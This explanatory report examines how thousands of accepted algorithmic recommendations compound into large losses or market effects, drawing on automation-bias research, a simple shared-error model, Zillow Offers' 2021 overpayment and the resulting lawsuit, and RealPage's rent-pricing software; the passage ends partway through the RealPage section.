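# How thousands of accepted algorithmic recommendations add up to large consequences for firms

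## Recommendations, acceptance and how small errors add up

Many firms use software that proposes a specific action and leave it to an employee to approve. A hotel's program suggests tonight's room rate. A landlord's suggests the rent on an empty flat, and a health insurer's may estimate how long a patient should stay in a nursing home. Each proposal is a recommendation: a specific action or number that a person or firm may accept, change or refuse. (The same word covers the films and products that websites suggest to their visitors, which are a different subject.)

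A single recommendation rarely matters much to a firm, but when a firm follows thousands that are wrong in the same way, the errors can add up to a large loss. This happened to Zillow, the American property website, which stopped buying homes in 2021 after losing hundreds of millions of dollars. Employees mostly see recommendations one at a time, and an error of two or three percent is very hard to notice in a single recommendation.

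### From data to decision

To produce a recommendation, software first gathers data, such as recent sales in a neighbourhood. A statistical model uses the data to make a prediction, for instance that a house would sell for $350,000. A rule then converts the prediction into a proposed action, perhaps an offer of $350,000 minus the cost of repairs and a target profit. Finally, an employee responds to the offer on the screen.

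Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the prediction from the rule that turns it into a recommendation, though people often call the two together "the algorithm". The paper separates them because the same prediction can lead to many different recommendations. A firm trying to grow quickly can offer more for every house without changing its forecast of what any house is worth. An error can therefore come from the forecast or from the rule, and the employee, who sees only one number, usually cannot tell which.

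Albright also ranks four ways of working by how much they rely on an algorithm:

1. People decide without one.
2. People see a prediction and decide what to do about it.
3. People see a prediction and a recommendation, and still decide.
4. A rule based on the algorithm dictates the outcome.

Only the last is full automation, which the FAA, the American aviation regulator, defines in its design standard *Automation* (2003) as a device or system independently doing what a person used to do. The third arrangement is closer to the fourth than it looks, because some software has an auto-accept setting, which puts recommendations into effect without a person's approval if they fall within set limits. A hotel manager who lets the program post any rate within $10 of yesterday's still has the right to refuse a rate but no longer uses it on most days.

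People accept a recommendation when they follow it and override it when they depart from it. The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that people follow, and it depends on how close a decision must be to the recommendation to count as following it. Suppose the program recommends $200 for a room and the manager charges $198. This is an override if only exact matches count, but an acceptance if differences of up to 2% are allowed. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the recommendations influenced decisions, because a manager who accepts a $200 recommendation might have charged $200 anyway. Measuring influence requires knowing what people would have done without the recommendation.

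### Why people accept

Albright found a setting that comes close to separating the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. Judges in Kentucky already received a prediction of each defendant's risk of rearrest or of missing court. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation to set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation did not change. Decisions without money bail then rose by 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk cases, which got no such recommendation. Some of that rise may have come from judges who had ignored the predictions until the policy required them to look. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the rest gives an effect of 30–40% for the recommendation alone in cases near the cut-off.

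The likely explanation is blame. A judge who goes against the advice and turns out wrong takes all the blame, while one who followed it shares the blame with whoever designed the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model the effect of such a cost in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Their decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one, where c₁ is the cost of playing safe needlessly and c₂ is the cost of a risk that goes bad. If these are the only costs, the person should take the risk whenever the chance of a bad outcome is at most c₁/(c₁ + c₂). If the person also bears a personal penalty d when a risk goes bad after the software advised safety, the threshold under a "safe" recommendation drops to c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + d).

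With invented costs of 1 and 3, the threshold is 25%, and a penalty of 1 lowers it to 20%. Someone who puts the chance at 22%, having already taken the recommendation into account, now plays safe even though the risk is worth taking. The decision then no longer reflects that person's private knowledge of the case, which is a large part of the reason for keeping a person involved. McLaughlin and Spiess propose withholding the recommendation where the algorithm is least certain. A pricing manager has less to fear than a judge who releases the wrong defendant, but McLaughlin and Spiess also count the wish to avoid an audit among the costs of deviating, and audits are common in firms.

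Apart from blame, people may accept a recommendation because it is the option already on the screen. *When and why defaults influence decisions*, by Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that making an option the default shifted choices by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. That is a considerable effect, but several of the studies found nothing significant and two found the reverse.

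Rejecting a recommendation also takes work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half of them had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. That group made fewer corrections and let more wrong figures through. The effect was small, and overall accuracy did not fall, because they also wrongly changed fewer correct figures. So a little extra work leads people to accept more wrong recommendations, without necessarily making more errors overall.

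Which kinds of error people caught may matter more for firms. Participants spotted 82% of misspelled or invented numbers but only 31% of figures that broke the definitions in the instructions. When software misapplies a rule everywhere, the error is closer to the kind that participants usually missed.

Software often makes better decisions than the people who override it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who overrode an algorithm and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, most of them no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. A firm that told its staff to override the software less would usually gain, until the software made an error that only the few employees who outperform it would have noticed.

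Acceptance becomes a problem when people follow advice whether or not it is right. Researchers call this automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured it with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot set up to give the right answer on some puzzles and a confident wrong answer on others. People who consulted it followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% of the puzzles right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was faulty, compared with 45.8% for those working alone. They were also more confident in their answers than those working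 alone, even though about half of the advice was wrong.

In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The rate at which people overrode faulty advice rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. The result is encouraging, but few firms can recreate those conditions. A pricing manager, for example, does not learn within seconds whether a rent was too high, and may never learn what a different rent would have brought in.

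*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues that is closer to professional work than puzzles are. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers created the suggestions themselves and included far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures do not carry over to a real clinic, but they suggest that expertise alone is not enough protection against wrong recommendations.

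Other evidence suggests that automation bias is weaker among experts. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine had similar conditions, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. Many of the strong results came from online workers with no stake in the answer, so the laboratory figures are probably too high for employees who know their market.

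Reluctance to use algorithms is also well documented. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who had made the same mistake. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), found that people use an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its output, even slightly. The right to override an algorithm can therefore raise acceptance, which complicates any argument that treats this right as a safeguard in itself.

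Which tendency is stronger seems to depend on the task. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies in which people preferred AI only where they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. MIT Sloan gives sales forecasting as an example that meets both conditions. In medical diagnosis, people often do want personal treatment. These are stated preferences, and an employee who has to approve forty prices in a morning may behave differently.

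### How errors add up

Beck and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Fort and Sagot that people's errors tend to be random when they label data by themselves, but follow more of a pattern when they start from a machine's suggestions. In a firm where a hundred managers set prices on their own, many of their mistakes offset one another. If they all accept the same program's prices, they share part of the same mistake, and that part doesn't cancel out.

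In a simple model, the error in each decision is b + e. The shared error, b, is the same in every decision. The independent error, e, differs from case to case, averages zero and has a standard deviation of s, which measures its typical size. Over N decisions, the shared errors add up to N × b. The independent errors partly cancel. Their variances add up to N × s², so their sum has a standard deviation of s × √N. Over 10,000 decisions, the shared errors therefore total 10,000 × b, while the standard deviation of the summed independent errors is only 100 × s.

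In an invented example, a firm buys homes worth $350,000 each, and its software sets offers that are 3% too high on average, with an independent error of 7%. On a single home, the average error b is $10,500 and the independent error s is $24,500.

| Homes bought | Total shared error | Spread of the independent part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,500 | $24,500 |
| 100 | $1.05 million | $245,000 |
| 7,000 | $73.5 million | about $2 million |

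On a single home, the 3% overpayment can't be distinguished from the independent error. If the independent errors follow a bell curve, the firm still buys about one home in three for less than it is worth, compared with one in two if the software had no shared error. An experienced buyer reviewing the files would see some bad purchases, some bargains and nothing very odd. Over 7,000 homes, the total overpayment is about 36 times the spread of the combined independent errors, which is too large for luck to explain.

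The buyer going through the files is carrying out a single-decision review, judging whether one recommendation is reasonable on its own facts. In an aggregate review, the firm examines the results or direction of many decisions together, for example by comparing what it paid for its last few hundred homes with what they later sold for. Sometimes no results are needed. If b comes from one instruction, such as an order to raise every offer by 3%, anyone who reads the instruction can see the problem on the first day.

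The example's most important assumption is that the independent errors are uncorrelated. Homes in one city share an economy, so an error on one is likely to come with an error on its neighbour. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the spread becomes s × √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)). A correlation of 0.01, too weak for anyone to notice in a pair of houses, raises the spread over 7,000 homes from $2 million to about $17 million. The shared error still dominates, but losses from bad luck can now be much larger and are harder to distinguish from losses caused by a software fault.

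Owners are more likely to accept a generous offer, so a firm will disproportionately buy homes it overvalued. The model leaves out this effect because it is also built on the assumption that independent errors still average zero among completed purchases. With the effect included, some of those errors no longer cancel out, and they raise the average cost of a purchase.

The $73.5 million figure also depends on b staying constant and staff accepting every offer. If staff instead override a fifth of the offers and get those right on average, the cost falls to $58.8 million. But if they override by adjusting the recommended number for reasons particular to each house, such as a damp cellar or a new roof, they reduce e but leave b unchanged, and the firm loses the same amount despite a respectable override rate.

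Finally, errors in opposite directions cancel out only in the total. This helps a firm that buys many homes, because a bargain on one can offset a bad purchase of another. But a patient whose insurer stops paying a week too early is not compensated when the same software gives someone else an extra week.

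## How Zillow Offers overpaid for thousands of homes

Zillow began as a website where Americans could look up what houses were worth. In April 2018 it started buying houses too. An owner could ask the new business, Zillow Offers, for a cash offer. If the owner accepted, Zillow bought the house, repaired it and put it back on the market. The industry calls such firms iBuyers, short for "instant buyers". Opendoor had been doing this since 2014 and Offerpad, a smaller rival, since 2015.

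Zillow charged sellers a fee, much like an estate agent's commission, and also hoped to sell mortgages and other services. It did not plan to profit from the houses themselves, and aimed to come within 2 percentage points of breaking even on them. Owners would turn down offers that looked low, and Zillow would lose money on offers that were too high. Margins that thin are only profitable at high volume, and Rich Barton, Zillow's co-founder and chief executive, set a goal of 5,000 homes a month.

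Most of the evidence about what happened inside Zillow comes from a lawsuit by its investors, led by Jeremy Jaeger. The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) relies on five anonymous former employees and on newspaper reports from after the collapse. No trial tested the employees' accounts, and Zillow denied fraud. The claims below about internal decisions are therefore allegations unless Zillow has confirmed them.

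### How Zillow priced a home

The investors describe the usual procedure in some detail. With an invented house, it runs like this:

1. The Zestimate, a computer model that estimates the current value of more than 100 million American homes, puts the house at $405,000.
2. One of Zillow's pricing analysts looks at the details and takes off $5,000 because the house is on a busy road.
3. Other models forecast how long the house will take to sell and how its value will change by then. They predict a sale in four months and a 2% rise, which turns $400,000 into $408,000. Zillow makes this its initial offer.
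4. If the owner is interested, Zillow sends a team to inspect the house. The team finds $9,000 of repairs, and Zillow deducts them to reach a final offer of $399,000.
5. The owner accepts or refuses. An owner who accepts picks a closing date between 7 and 90 days away.

If every step is right, Zillow spends $408,000 buying and repairing the house, then resells it for $408,000. The fee has to cover the cost of holding and selling it.

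The forecast in the third step carries the most risk. Four months is a third of a year, so an error of 6 percentage points in the annual growth rate puts the predicted resale price off by about 2%, which is the whole margin. Growth rates were changing by more than that. Tucker (2021) told a committee of Congress that annual growth in home values had risen from less than 4% in February 2020 to more than 13% in May 2021. A mistake about growth is also a shared error that affects every house Zillow is bidding on in that market, unlike a mistake about a busy road, which affects one house.

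### From offers that were too low to offers that were too high

At the start of 2021, Zillow was offering too little. Homes it resold in the first quarter returned 5.49% before interest, far above the 2% limit, because prices had risen faster than its models predicted. Owners could see the same rise and often got a better deal elsewhere. Zillow bought 1,856 homes that quarter, fewer than it had planned, and was falling behind Opendoor. According to The Wall Street Journal, a senior vice president told a meeting that the situation was "code red".

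Zillow was meanwhile relying more heavily on its software. On 25 February it began to use the Zestimate as its opening cash offer on some homes, so owners who looked up their homes on the website saw a price Zillow was offering to pay. By June it was doing this for about 900,000 homes in 23 markets. That month it also launched a new version of the Zestimate, built on a neural network, which it said would react faster to market trends.

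The investors allege that in the spring, managers also started a plan to buy more homes by paying more for them. They called it Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with Opendoor. The plan used overlays, which are across-the-board adjustments to a model's output. A former Zillow data scientist recalled a first increase averaging about 4% around the start of June, and a total of 7–8% by the end of July. A former pricing analyst dated the earliest add-ons to March. The analyst first saw them on about a tenth of offers, at around $10,000 each. By September they were on about 90% of offers, and the largest the analyst remembered was $100,000.

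A 7% overlay would add about $28,600 to the initial offer on the invented house, nearly six times what the analyst deducted for the busy road.

The overlays left the analysts with much less influence. They still filled in a spreadsheet for each house and could change most of the values in it, but the former analyst said the add-on was locked. In one case, the analyst priced a house at $800,000 and the system added $75,000. Analysts could still override the model's estimate for a particular house, but they couldn't change the add-on, which introduced the same kind of error everywhere.

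The former analyst told a manager that the add-ons were distorting the valuations, but said the manager never followed up. Colleagues complained on Slack to the machine-learning team, which insisted that the amounts were correct. The data scientist asked a superior whether Zillow was worried about overpricing, and the superior replied that the company was willing to take more risk. A renovation manager in the Southeast recalled senior staff saying at regional meetings that Zillow was overpaying on purpose to gain market share.

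These recollections date from after the collapse, and the investors' lawyers chose which ones to use. The analyst also had a personal grievance, because Zillow graded analysts on the accuracy of their valuations and the add-ons made theirs look less accurate. After reviewing homes that had sat unsold for 60 or 90 days, the analyst always concluded that they would have sold at the original price and that the add-on had prevented it. That may be right, but the analyst was judging their own valuations. The warnings are more credible because people in different jobs and regions described the same thing, and Zillow later confirmed part of it.

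Repairs became a second problem. To make its final offers more attractive, Zillow allegedly deducted less for renovation, which meant doing less work and paying contractors less for it. A former employee said Zillow cut contractors' rates by about 20%. Many contractors stopped taking its jobs just as the number of houses was rising sharply. In one southeastern market, the number of homes in or awaiting renovation rose from the usual 300 or so to about 700 in June and 1,000 in September.

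On 18 October, Zillow confirmed that it would sign no new contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year. It blamed the renovation backlog and did not mention prices. Two weeks later KeyBanc Capital Markets, an investment bank, reported that Zillow had listed 66% of its homes for less than it had paid, at an average discount of 4.5%. About one home in three was therefore listed at or above cost, much as in the previous section's invented example of a 3% shared error. The split was far more lopsided within single cities, and in Phoenix Zillow was asking less than it had paid for 93% of its homes. On 2 November Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

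### What the purchases cost

Zillow did most of the buying late, according to its own figures. The investors cite the numbers for the first half of the year and for fourth-quarter purchases in the complaint. Michigan Public (2021) reported the third-quarter numbers from Zillow's announcement, and Zillow (2022) gave its fourth-quarter sales in a letter to shareholders.

| Quarter of 2021 | Homes bought | Homes sold | Homes held at the end |
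|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,856 | 1,965 | 1,422 |
| Second | 3,805 | 2,086 | 3,142 |
| Third | 9,680 | 3,032 | about 9,800 |
| Fourth | 8,594 | 8,353 | about 10,000 |

Zillow made more than three-quarters of the year's 23,935 purchases in the second half, after the overlays had allegedly reached their full size. It stopped signing contracts in October but still bought 8,594 homes in the fourth quarter, because it had already agreed to buy them at the old prices and owners could choose a closing date up to three months ahead. Zillow therefore kept buying homes that it already expected to resell at a loss.

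Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million in the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. That is about $31,400 for each of the 9,680 homes it bought that quarter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), citing Bloomberg, reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. The write-down per home was therefore close to 8% of that average price.

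The $31,400 is more than Zillow overpaid, for two reasons. The calculation subtracts the cost of selling each home from its expected price, so part of the $31,400 is fees that Zillow would have owed anyway. Accounting rules also require a firm to write down homes on which it expects a loss, but do not allow it to write up homes on which it expects a gain.

Zillow then expected to lose another $240–265 million, mainly on homes it had not yet received. The actual fourth-quarter write-down was smaller, at $93 million, because resale prices held up better than Zillow had feared. Added to the earlier write-down, this comes to about $400 million, or $22,000 for each home bought in the second half of the year.

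A more direct measure is Zillow's average loss on the homes it sold in the fourth quarter, which was $24,738 per home before interest, or 6.19% of the sale price. (The same letter reports a small gross profit of $1,714 per home, but only because the earlier write-down had lowered the cost of those homes in the accounts.) In the second quarter, Zillow had earned an average return of 5.76% per home. Its return therefore fell by about 12 percentage points in six months, although it had aimed to stay within a 4-point range.

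The division that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax in 2021. That figure also includes salaries, marketing, interest and the cost of closing down, so it overstates the loss from overpaying for homes.

### Bad forecasts or a decision to pay more

On its earnings call that day, Zillow (2021) blamed its forecasts, telling investors that it needed to predict prices three to six months ahead and had missed in both directions by much more than it had thought possible. Outsiders found this plausible. "COVID broke our models," said Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing data firm Zonda, in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*. Zillow's record also fits this explanation. Its offers were too low in the first quarter and too high in the third, and in November it overestimated its remaining losses by about $160 million.

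The investors argue that the forecasts did not matter because managers had decided to override them. They point out that purchases doubled in the quarter when the main overlays began and more than doubled again in the next. They also cite former employees who said the purpose was to win market share.

Zillow has since conceded some of this in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the US Supreme Court in June 2026 to hear its appeal. Its lawyers wrote that the company had made adjustments to avoid offering too little while prices were rising rapidly, and that these adjustments "began to overshoot the mark" when price growth slowed in the summer of 2021. Both sides now agree that people at Zillow raised the offers by hand and that the offers ended up too high. Zillow still says the adjustments were meant to make the prices more accurate, while the investors say they were meant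 to buy more homes whatever the price.

The former pricing analyst, one of the investors' own witnesses, offers Zillow some support. The analyst believed that the add-ons reflected where the machine-learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days, but could not say why. If so, the overlay was itself a forecast. Zillow probably wanted both more accurate prices and more purchases. In the spring of 2021 it was making too much on each house and buying too few, so either aim would have led it to pay more.

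A rough calculation suggests that the overlays alone do not account for the losses. Homes sold in the second quarter returned 5.8%. If Zillow had paid 7–8% more for them, the return would have been about −2%, at the edge of its target. The actual return in the fourth quarter was −6.2%, so about 4 percentage points must have come from elsewhere. The calculation relies on one person's memory of the size of the overlays and assumes that nothing else about the homes changed, so it gives only an idea of the proportions.

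Slower price growth probably explains a good part of the rest. Homes bought early in the year gained from a price rise that Zillow had not expected, and homes bought later did not. For this to explain all 4 points, annual growth would have had to fall about 12 points short over a four-month holding period, which is nearly all of the growth Tucker reported for May.

Another possible cause is that Zillow corrected the same mistake twice. The overlays made up for a model that reacted too slowly to rising prices. In June Zillow launched a model that reacted faster, and if the overlays stayed in place, Zillow's offers would have counted some of the rise twice. The investors do not allege this, and the data scientist said only that Zillow had not changed its algorithms in order to raise offers. But the data scientist doubted that anyone removed the overlays in August, when the purchasing target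 was within reach, and the analyst saw add-ons until November.

Renovation delays also cost money, though less than the size of the backlog suggests. Former employees and Business Insider estimated that keeping an unsold house cost between $100 and $300 a day, and the investors use an average of $208. An extra month therefore cost about $6,200, or 1.6% of the price of a $400,000 home. The indirect cost may have been larger, because a house delayed by two months was exposed to two more months of a slowing market. By then Zillow was also selling in a hurry, which usually means accepting lower prices. It had expected to sell 5,000 homes in the fourth quarter and sold 8,353.

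Zillow's rivals did better in the same market, which makes it harder to blame the market alone. Opendoor and Offerpad were bidding for similar houses in many of the same cities, and neither had to stop. In the third quarter of 2021, Opendoor reported buying 15,181 homes, over 50% more than Zillow, and a net loss of $57 million for the whole company. Offerpad reported a loss of about $15 million. But in the third quarter of 2022, after mortgage rates had risen and prices had begun to fall, Opendoor reported a net loss of $928 million. It had priced better than Zillow in 2021, but now it too was holding thousands of homes that it had bought for too much.

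The most likely explanation is that Zillow's models lagged the market in early 2021, managers compensated with a blunt increase to offers in every region, and nobody reversed it when the market slowed. Zillow is therefore an imperfect example of small errors adding up unseen. Most of the increase came from a few decisions, which staff allegedly discussed in monthly planning meetings, and analysts could see its size in their spreadsheets. They could not tell whether it was wrong, because that depended on what the houses would sell for months later.

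### Adverse selection

Zillow could have lost money even if its offers had been right on average, because of adverse selection, which the error model in the previous section left out. Owners know things about their houses that are missing from a model's data, such as a damp smell or a noisy neighbour, so they can often tell when an offer is generous.

Suppose three houses look identical to the software, and it values each at $400,000. They are really worth $380,000, $400,000 and $420,000, so the software is right on average. If each owner sells only when the offer is at least what the house is worth, the first two accept and the third refuses. Zillow pays $800,000 for houses worth $780,000, losing an average of $10,000 per house, or 2.5% of the price. That exceeds the 2% limit even though the valuations had no shared error.

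If an overlay raises all three of Zillow's offers by 5%, to $420,000, the third owner accepts as well. Zillow now pays $1.26 million for houses worth $1.2 million, so its total loss triples from $20,000 to $60,000. The loss per house only doubles, because the higher offer also attracts a better house. A manager watching the average would therefore underestimate how fast the total was growing.

Competition adds to the problem because an owner who gets offers from Zillow, Opendoor and Offerpad will normally take the highest. Each firm therefore tends to win the houses it has overvalued compared with its rivals, and a firm that has just raised its offers by several percent will win more of these houses.

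Zillow had some evidence that its offers were fair. In February 2021 its chief analytics officer, Stan Humphries, said on television that owners who turned Zillow down and sold in the usual way got within 1% of what Zillow had offered. In the example, the house that Zillow failed to buy is worth 5% more than the offer. If the actual difference was at most 1%, adverse selection would seem to have been slight.

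This reassurance is much weaker than it looks, because Zillow bought from only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer, as it told investors in November. If its offers were exactly right on average across everyone who asked, but 5% too high on the tenth of homes it bought, then they were only 0.56% too low on average for the other nine-tenths, since 0.1 × 5 = 0.9 × 0.56. That is within 1%. Even if Zillow had overpaid by 9% on every home it bought, the average gap among the refusals would be only 1%.

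The comparison that Humphries cited could hardly have revealed adverse selection, because almost all owners refused and the selection was concentrated in the few who accepted. The claim also dates from before the main overlays and covers none of the homes on which Zillow lost the most. The resale prices of the homes Zillow bought are a better test. Zillow was making healthy profits on them in early 2021, so if adverse selection was costing it money, rising prices were hiding the loss.

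Research on other iBuyers from before the collapse suggests that the effect is real. In *Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) found that iBuyers sold homes quickly, earned a spread of about 5%, and kept to places where houses were easy to sell and automated valuations had small errors. They argue that iBuyers limited themselves this way because of adverse selection. A fast offer has to leave out whatever an algorithm cannot measure, and owners can take advantage of the gap, but valuing a house properly takes away the speed that owners are paying for. In their model, buying and reselling is profitable only for the houses that are easiest to value and sell, whose owners need the service least.

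If they are right, Zillow could grow only up to a limit before its purchases got worse. A plan to buy as many homes as possible, in 25 markets, would have pushed it towards that limit even with perfect price forecasts.

### Whether the Zestimate moved the market it was measuring

Comparing offers with later sale prices can also make Zillow's valuations look more accurate than they are. The Zestimate is public, and owners look at it when they decide what to ask for a house. If buyers and sellers both use it as a guide, houses will tend to sell near it even when it is wrong. From February 2021, Zillow also used the Zestimate as its opening bid on hundreds of thousands of homes, so the bid was the same number that may have influenced the eventual sale price.

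Fu, Jin and Liu (2022) tested for this influence in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* They studied Zillow's updates to its algorithm, which changed the Zestimates of houses that had not themselves changed. They needed these updates because Zestimates and sale prices both depend on what a house is worth, so comparing the two would not be enough to show influence. Asking prices and sale prices moved in response to the changed Zestimates. In turn, when an owner listed or sold a house, Zillow's software soon revised the Zestimates for that house and for similar ones nearby.

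A loop like this could make an error grow, but only if each step passed on more than it received. Suppose a Zestimate that is $10,000 too high raises sale prices by $5,000, and those sales raise the next Zestimates by $2,500. The error soon fades. Fu, Jin and Liu found that every effect in the chain was sizeable but less than one-for-one, and in their simulations disturbances died out. They also examined the shock of March 2020, when the American government declared a national emergency over COVID-19, and found that the initial disturbance faded within a few months.

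The Zestimate therefore probably did not cause a lasting rise in house prices that Zillow then had to pay. But Zillow held houses for only a few months, so even a temporary error could matter if the company bought at the start of it and sold at the end.

### The lawsuit

The investors sued Zillow over what it had told them, not for overpaying, which is legal. On 5 August 2021 Zillow announced that it had bought a record number of homes and credited its progress in strengthening its pricing models. It did not mention the overlays. The investors argued that the announcement would lead anyone to think the software was getting better at valuing houses, when Zillow was simply paying more for them. They made a similar complaint about Zillow's claim that savings on renovation would last. After the bad news of early November, Zillow's shares lost about a third of their value in two days.

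In August 2024, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington allowed the shareholders to sue as a group (*Order*, 2024). An appeals court upheld this in September 2025, and Zillow asked the Supreme Court to step in. Zillow argued that the announcements that sent the shares down contained nothing about manual adjustments or renovation budgets, so the fall was not evidence of what investors would have done had they known about them in August 2021.

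The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal in early October 2026. *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026) reported on 28 October that Zillow had agreed to pay the settlement in cash, about $48 million of it from insurance, without admitting wrongdoing. It still needed a judge's approval when Zillow announced it. If the judge approves the settlement, no jury will decide whether Zillow's managers raised the offers to correct a slow model or to catch up with Opendoor.

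## How landlords came to follow RealPage's daily rent recommendations

Zillow wrote its own pricing software and lost money when its offers were too high. Landlords who want pricing software usually buy it from RealPage, a Texas company that says it has at least 80% of the American market, so competing landlords often use the same programs. A landlord who charges too much loses tenants to nearby buildings. But if those buildings also charge too much, the landlord may earn more, and has less reason than Zillow had to look for a mistake.

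Much of the evidence comes from an antitrust case. The Department of Justice and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large property companies as defendants in January 2025. Their amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), quotes RealPage's training material, internal messages and sworn testimony, all selected by the government's lawyers. RealPage denies wrongdoing and settled with the federal government before trial, so no jury evaluated these claims.

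### Three pricing programs

RealPage's older main program was YieldStar. Its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), shares much of YieldStar's code but forecasts more precisely, according to RealPage. Landlords used the two programs for buildings with about 3 million flats.

RealPage acquired the third program, Lease Rent Options (LRO), in 2017. LRO relies mainly on information about competing buildings that landlords enter each week, after collecting it from public websites or asking the competitors. A few landlords also pay for a feature that supplies results from RealPage's telephone surveys.

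RealPage planned to retire YieldStar and LRO by the end of 2024. In September 2026 it was still licensing three pricing products, including AIRM, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026).

YieldStar and AIRM drew on competitors' private records. Every night, each landlord's system sent RealPage the rent on every signed lease after discounts, the length of the lease, and the number of people who had visited or applied. These records are more useful than adverts, which show only asking rents and leave out renewals. RealPage also collected records from landlords who bought its other products, such as its property management software, which gave it data on more than 16 million flats. So a landlord who set every rent by hand could still be supplying data for a competitor's recommendations.

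AIRM first used the records to train its models of supply and demand. This produced a set of numbers, much like the coefficients in a regression, that AIRM applied to every customer in the country. RealPage usually repeated the training three or four times a year. If the numbers overstated what tenants would accept, thousands of buildings with different owners would share the error. The government's case concerns competitors who shared data and aligned their prices, and it doesn't depend on such an error.

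### One morning's recommendation

Each night YieldStar or AIRM produced a rent for every floor plan, which is a group of flats in one building with a similar size and layout. Suppose that a building's one-bedroom flats cost $2,000 a month yesterday. (The building and all its numbers are invented, but the steps follow the complaint.)

For each building, the software picked comparable ones nearby and used their signed leases to calculate a range of rents, such as $1,850 to $2,200. It then compared the building's own leasing with a forecast. If the forecast was six new leases by that date and the building had signed eight, demand was stronger than expected and the software would recommend a higher rent. If competitors' rents had gone up, it could also recommend an increase for a building that was on track, so that the building kept its place in the range.

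The software decided how much to change the rent by estimating how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent. It could then work out the largest increase that would still fill the target number of flats, or the smallest cut needed to fill them. In the example, it recommends $2,030, an increase of 1.5%.

The rule behind the recommendations allowed YieldStar and AIRM to go above the top of the competitors' range of rents but not below the bottom. In the example, the software could recommend $2,250 but never $1,800, however many flats were empty. This bias would be hard to spot in an ordinary recommendation such as $2,030, but anyone who read the rule could have seen it without looking at any rents.

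Some buildings had too little history for RealPage to estimate how tenants would respond to a new rent. For these, it used private records from a similar building nearby, which it called a surrogate. Two competitors with the same surrogates would get similar estimates of demand and therefore similar rents. One of the country's largest landlords used surrogates at more than 80% of its properties.

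In the morning, the property manager could accept the recommended $2,030, keep yesterday's $2,000, or type in another figure, such as $1,980. Only the last counts as an override in the complaint, but a manager who keeps yesterday's rent has also refused the recommendation. The manager had the same choices for renewals.

The software then turned the floor plan rent into a price for each flat. For a flat on the eighth floor, it might add $50 for the view and take off $20 because the flat had been empty for six weeks. It also adjusted for the length of the lease. If a large share of a building's leases end in the same month, the landlord has many flats to fill at once and may have to cut rents. To avoid this, the software might add $40 to the price of a 12-month lease, which would nudge applicants towards 11 or 13 months. This adjustment could only raise a price, so a lease that ended in a quiet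 month got no discount.

Many landlords could not see all the reasons for such an adjustment in their own records. RealPage strongly recommended a setting called market seasonality, which made the software also count the flats that competitors were likely to have available at the time.

An applicant for a 12-month lease on the eighth-floor flat would therefore see $2,100 if the manager had accepted the recommendation, $2,070 if they had kept yesterday's rent, and $2,050 if they had entered $1,980. All three prices include the $40 for lease length.

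### Why refusing took more effort

Landlords did not have to follow the recommendations (Fortune, 2025), but the Department of Justice alleges that RealPage made accepting them much easier than refusing them.

A manager could accept the recommendations for every floor plan at once but had to refuse them one at a time. Each refusal, including a decision to keep the current rent, needed a written reason. Beck and colleagues' experiment with greenhouse gas figures suggests that even a small burden of this kind leads people to accept more wrong recommendations.

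RealPage also didn't accept a mere preference for a different rent as a reason. The manager had to name something the model couldn't take into account, such as renovations in the building or construction nearby. This rule probably did more harm than the extra typing. Building work affects one property, so a manager who allows for it corrects an independent error. But a manager who thought the recommendations were too high in general, which would be a shared error, had no obvious way to turn that opinion into an acceptable reason.

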